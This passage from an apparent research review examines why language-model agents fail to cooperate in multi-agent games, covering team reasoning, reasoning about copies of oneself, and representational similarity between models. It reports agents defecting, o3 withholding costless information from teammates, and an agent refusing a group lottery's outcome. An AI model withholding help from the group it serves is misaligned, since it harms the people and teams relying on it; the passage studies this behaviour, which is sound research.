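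One of the chosen agents at first wrote that it was "Happy to go if the group thinks I should". The group never gave a clear answer, and by the seventh day the agent had decided to stay. A rule that made the lottery binding might have saved the crew, but the agent's later refusal shows that confusion wasn't the whole problem. Leaving meant almost certain death, so this case differs greatly from sharing a document.

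### Individual reasoning can't pick the joint outcome

The last explanation is that players ask the wrong question. A player who asks "What should I do, given what the others will do?" may never reach the outcome that is best for everyone, however well they reason.

Economists illustrate this with a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose High or Low. If both choose High, each gets 2 points. If both choose Low, each gets 1, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. High is obviously the sensible choice, but a player who reasons only about best responses can conclude only that they should choose whatever the other player will choose. The other player faces the same problem, so neither can decide by predicting the other.

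#### Team reasoning

A player using team reasoning asks "What should we do?", works out the best combination of choices for the group, and does their part. This leads them to choose High in Hi-Lo and to contribute in a public goods game.

The theory of team reasoning has several versions. In Michael Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), how a person sees the situation determines whether they ask "What should I do?" or "What should we do?" before they weigh the options. In Robert Sugden's *Team Reasoning and Intentional Cooperation for Mutual Benefit* (2014), the group aims to benefit every member, and members need some assurance that the others will do their part. Andrew Colman and Natalie Gold's *Team Reasoning* (2018) reviews the theories and the experiments on people, and argues that team reasoning explains coordination that ordinary game theory can't.

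If models lack this way of thinking, they should fail even in games where nobody gains by defecting. The stag hunt in *Avalon-M1* fits this prediction well. Each of eight agents could take a guaranteed 4 tokens by hunting hare, or join a stag hunt that would pay more if at least six took part. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% during training, even though later versions wrote about 1,100 words before deciding, up from 700.

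Explicitly self-interested language didn't increase. The agents mostly reasoned that too few others might join, and this expectation can be self-fulfilling. If each of the seven others independently joins 56% of the time, at least five join in only about a third of rounds. At 98%, at least five almost always join. In a cautious group, an agent therefore has good reason to play safe if it bases its choice on what the others will do, but it would choose stag if it based its choice on what the group should do.

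Team reasoning is less relevant where helping requires no sacrifice. Yadav and colleagues cite it as one reason why their agents should share, but an agent that accepts the group's goal can reach that choice through ordinary individual reasoning, because sending information can raise the team's revenue and never lowers it, whatever the others do. A lack of team reasoning therefore can't explain why o3 withheld information.

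#### Reasoning about copies of oneself

Self-play offers another route to cooperation, because a model that decides to contribute can expect its copies to do the same.

Suppose each other player has a probability *q* of making the same choice as you because it reasons in the same way. Otherwise, its choice has nothing to do with yours. With *N* players and a multiplier of α, contributing one point is then worth

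$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\bigl[1 + (N-1)q\bigr] - 1$$

to the player who gives it. This is positive when

$$q > \frac{N-\alpha}{\alpha(N-1)}$$

In Li and Shirado's four-player game, the threshold is one-third. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' seven-player game, it is about 56% for a single round without sanctions. The same thresholds apply to a team reasoner who wants the team's members to earn as much as possible and thinks each other player has a probability *q* of belonging to the team.

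Philosophers disagree about whether a player should contribute when the other players are copies of it. The player's choice doesn't cause the copies to choose the same way, so a player who counts only the effects of its own choice should keep its points. A player who treats its choice as evidence of what the copies will do should contribute. Whether a model cooperates in self-play therefore depends on its view of decision theory as well as its intelligence.

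Kundu and colleagues found that some recent models do reason this way when told how similar the other player is. Most self-play experiments don't give models that information.

Naming the other player doesn't reliably have the same effect. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, ran a 20-round public goods game for two players, with 10 points per round and a marginal return of 0.8. They told each model that it was playing either another AI agent or a model with its own name. The second claim was false, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B.

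When both players were told to maximise their own payoff, seeing their own name raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points. The paper's text describes a fall, but its table shows a rise. The rise fits reasoning about copies, because cooperating in a single round of this game gives a player a higher expected payoff if *q* is above 25%. But when both players were told to prioritise collective welfare, seeing their own name lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points. With neutral instructions, it changed contributions by at most about half a point.

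These effects nearly disappeared in a second experiment, where the prompts were reworded and no longer repeated the rules or asked for reasons. When both players had the same type of instruction, every change was below 0.7 points. The prompts also never gave the models their own names, so some models may not have recognised them. Sonnet 4 once wrote that the name "Claude Sonnet 4" "suggests I'm playing against another AI", without noting that the other player might be itself.

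#### Models that represent text in similar ways

Similarity may help even if no model reasons about it. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) formed all 276 possible pairs from 23 open models, including each model with itself. They gave every model the same texts and recorded its internal activity. They used centered kernel alignment to score how similarly the two models in a pair arrange those texts internally, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for matching arrangements.

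The pairs then played four games. In the public goods game, each player started with $100 and decided how much to contribute in each of five rounds. The pool grew by 30% each round, and the players split it equally. After each round, they saw each other's choices and reasons.

Some models earn more with any partner, so Potter and colleagues fitted a regression that allows for this:

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

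Here Y is the outcome when models *i* and *j* play, CKA is their similarity, and *u* and *v* represent each model's usual results. The slope β measures how much better similar pairs do after accounting for those usual results. α is the baseline here, not the multiplier.

Earnings in the public goods game rose by 30–35% for each unit of similarity, depending on which texts the researchers used. Pairs' similarity scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.92 on the main version of the measure, so the most similar pairs earned roughly 27% more than the least similar ones. More similar pairs also did better at guessing each other's secret words and at dividing a dollar.

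Similarity still predicted earnings in the public goods game after the researchers controlled for how close the two players' contributions were. Across the cooperation games, it also remained the strongest predictor after they controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size.

The players didn't know how similar they were, so the link between similarity and cooperation isn't evidence that models reason about their copies. The link was strongest for similarity in the early layers, which Potter and colleagues think suggests that a shared basic understanding of words matters most. Similar models may understand each other's reasons more easily. If so, the result supports the view that cooperation depends more on skill at understanding a partner than on a new principle of choice.

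If similar models cooperate more easily, self-play may make a model look more cooperative than it would be in a group of different models. But o3 did badly with nine copies of itself, so similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation.

### Which explanations can be true together

In the table, "yes" means the explanation predicts the finding, "no" means it predicts something else, and a dash means it makes no clear prediction.

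| Explanation | Recent models defect in one-shot games | GPT-4o gives less after writing out steps | Claude 3.7 barely changes with thinking | o3 withholds free help | Coding pairs with a shared goal fail | New option names change choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the game as written | yes | yes | no | no | – | no |
| Contest mindset from reasoning training | yes | partly | no | yes | – | – |
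| Familiar game or script | partly | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Deliberation overrides first response | no | yes | no | – | – | – |
| Developer's later training | – | no | yes | partly | – | no |
| Willing but unable | – | – | – | partly | yes | – |
| No joint principle | yes | – | – | no | partly | – |

No single explanation covers all the evidence, but some of them work together. A developer's training could determine what a model aims for, and better reasoning could help it pursue that aim. Lack of skill would then limit how much it achieves with others. This combination accounts for Claude's steady contributions, recent models' defection when told to maximise their own points, and the failures of coding pairs. A cue such as a revenue board or a familiar name could also change which aim the model infers it should pursue.

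Results from the games so far don't distinguish between two of the explanations for GPT-4o's drop. Reasoning may have helped it find the choice that earns the most points, or reasoning itself may have made it more selfish, and both lead to the same choice. Running the four-player game with reasoning on and off, while asking the model to maximise the group's total, could separate them. With reasoning on, contributions should stay high or rise if reasoning only helps a model reach its goal, but they should still fall if it brings in selfishness or a contest mindset.

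That experiment wouldn't show where any selfishness came from. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one base model on the same tasks, rewarding one for each agent's own success and the other for the group's. If both copies became less cooperative, the reward probably wouldn't be the cause. If only the copy rewarded for individual success did, that would be direct evidence for Li and Shirado's suggestion about competitive training, which has none so far.
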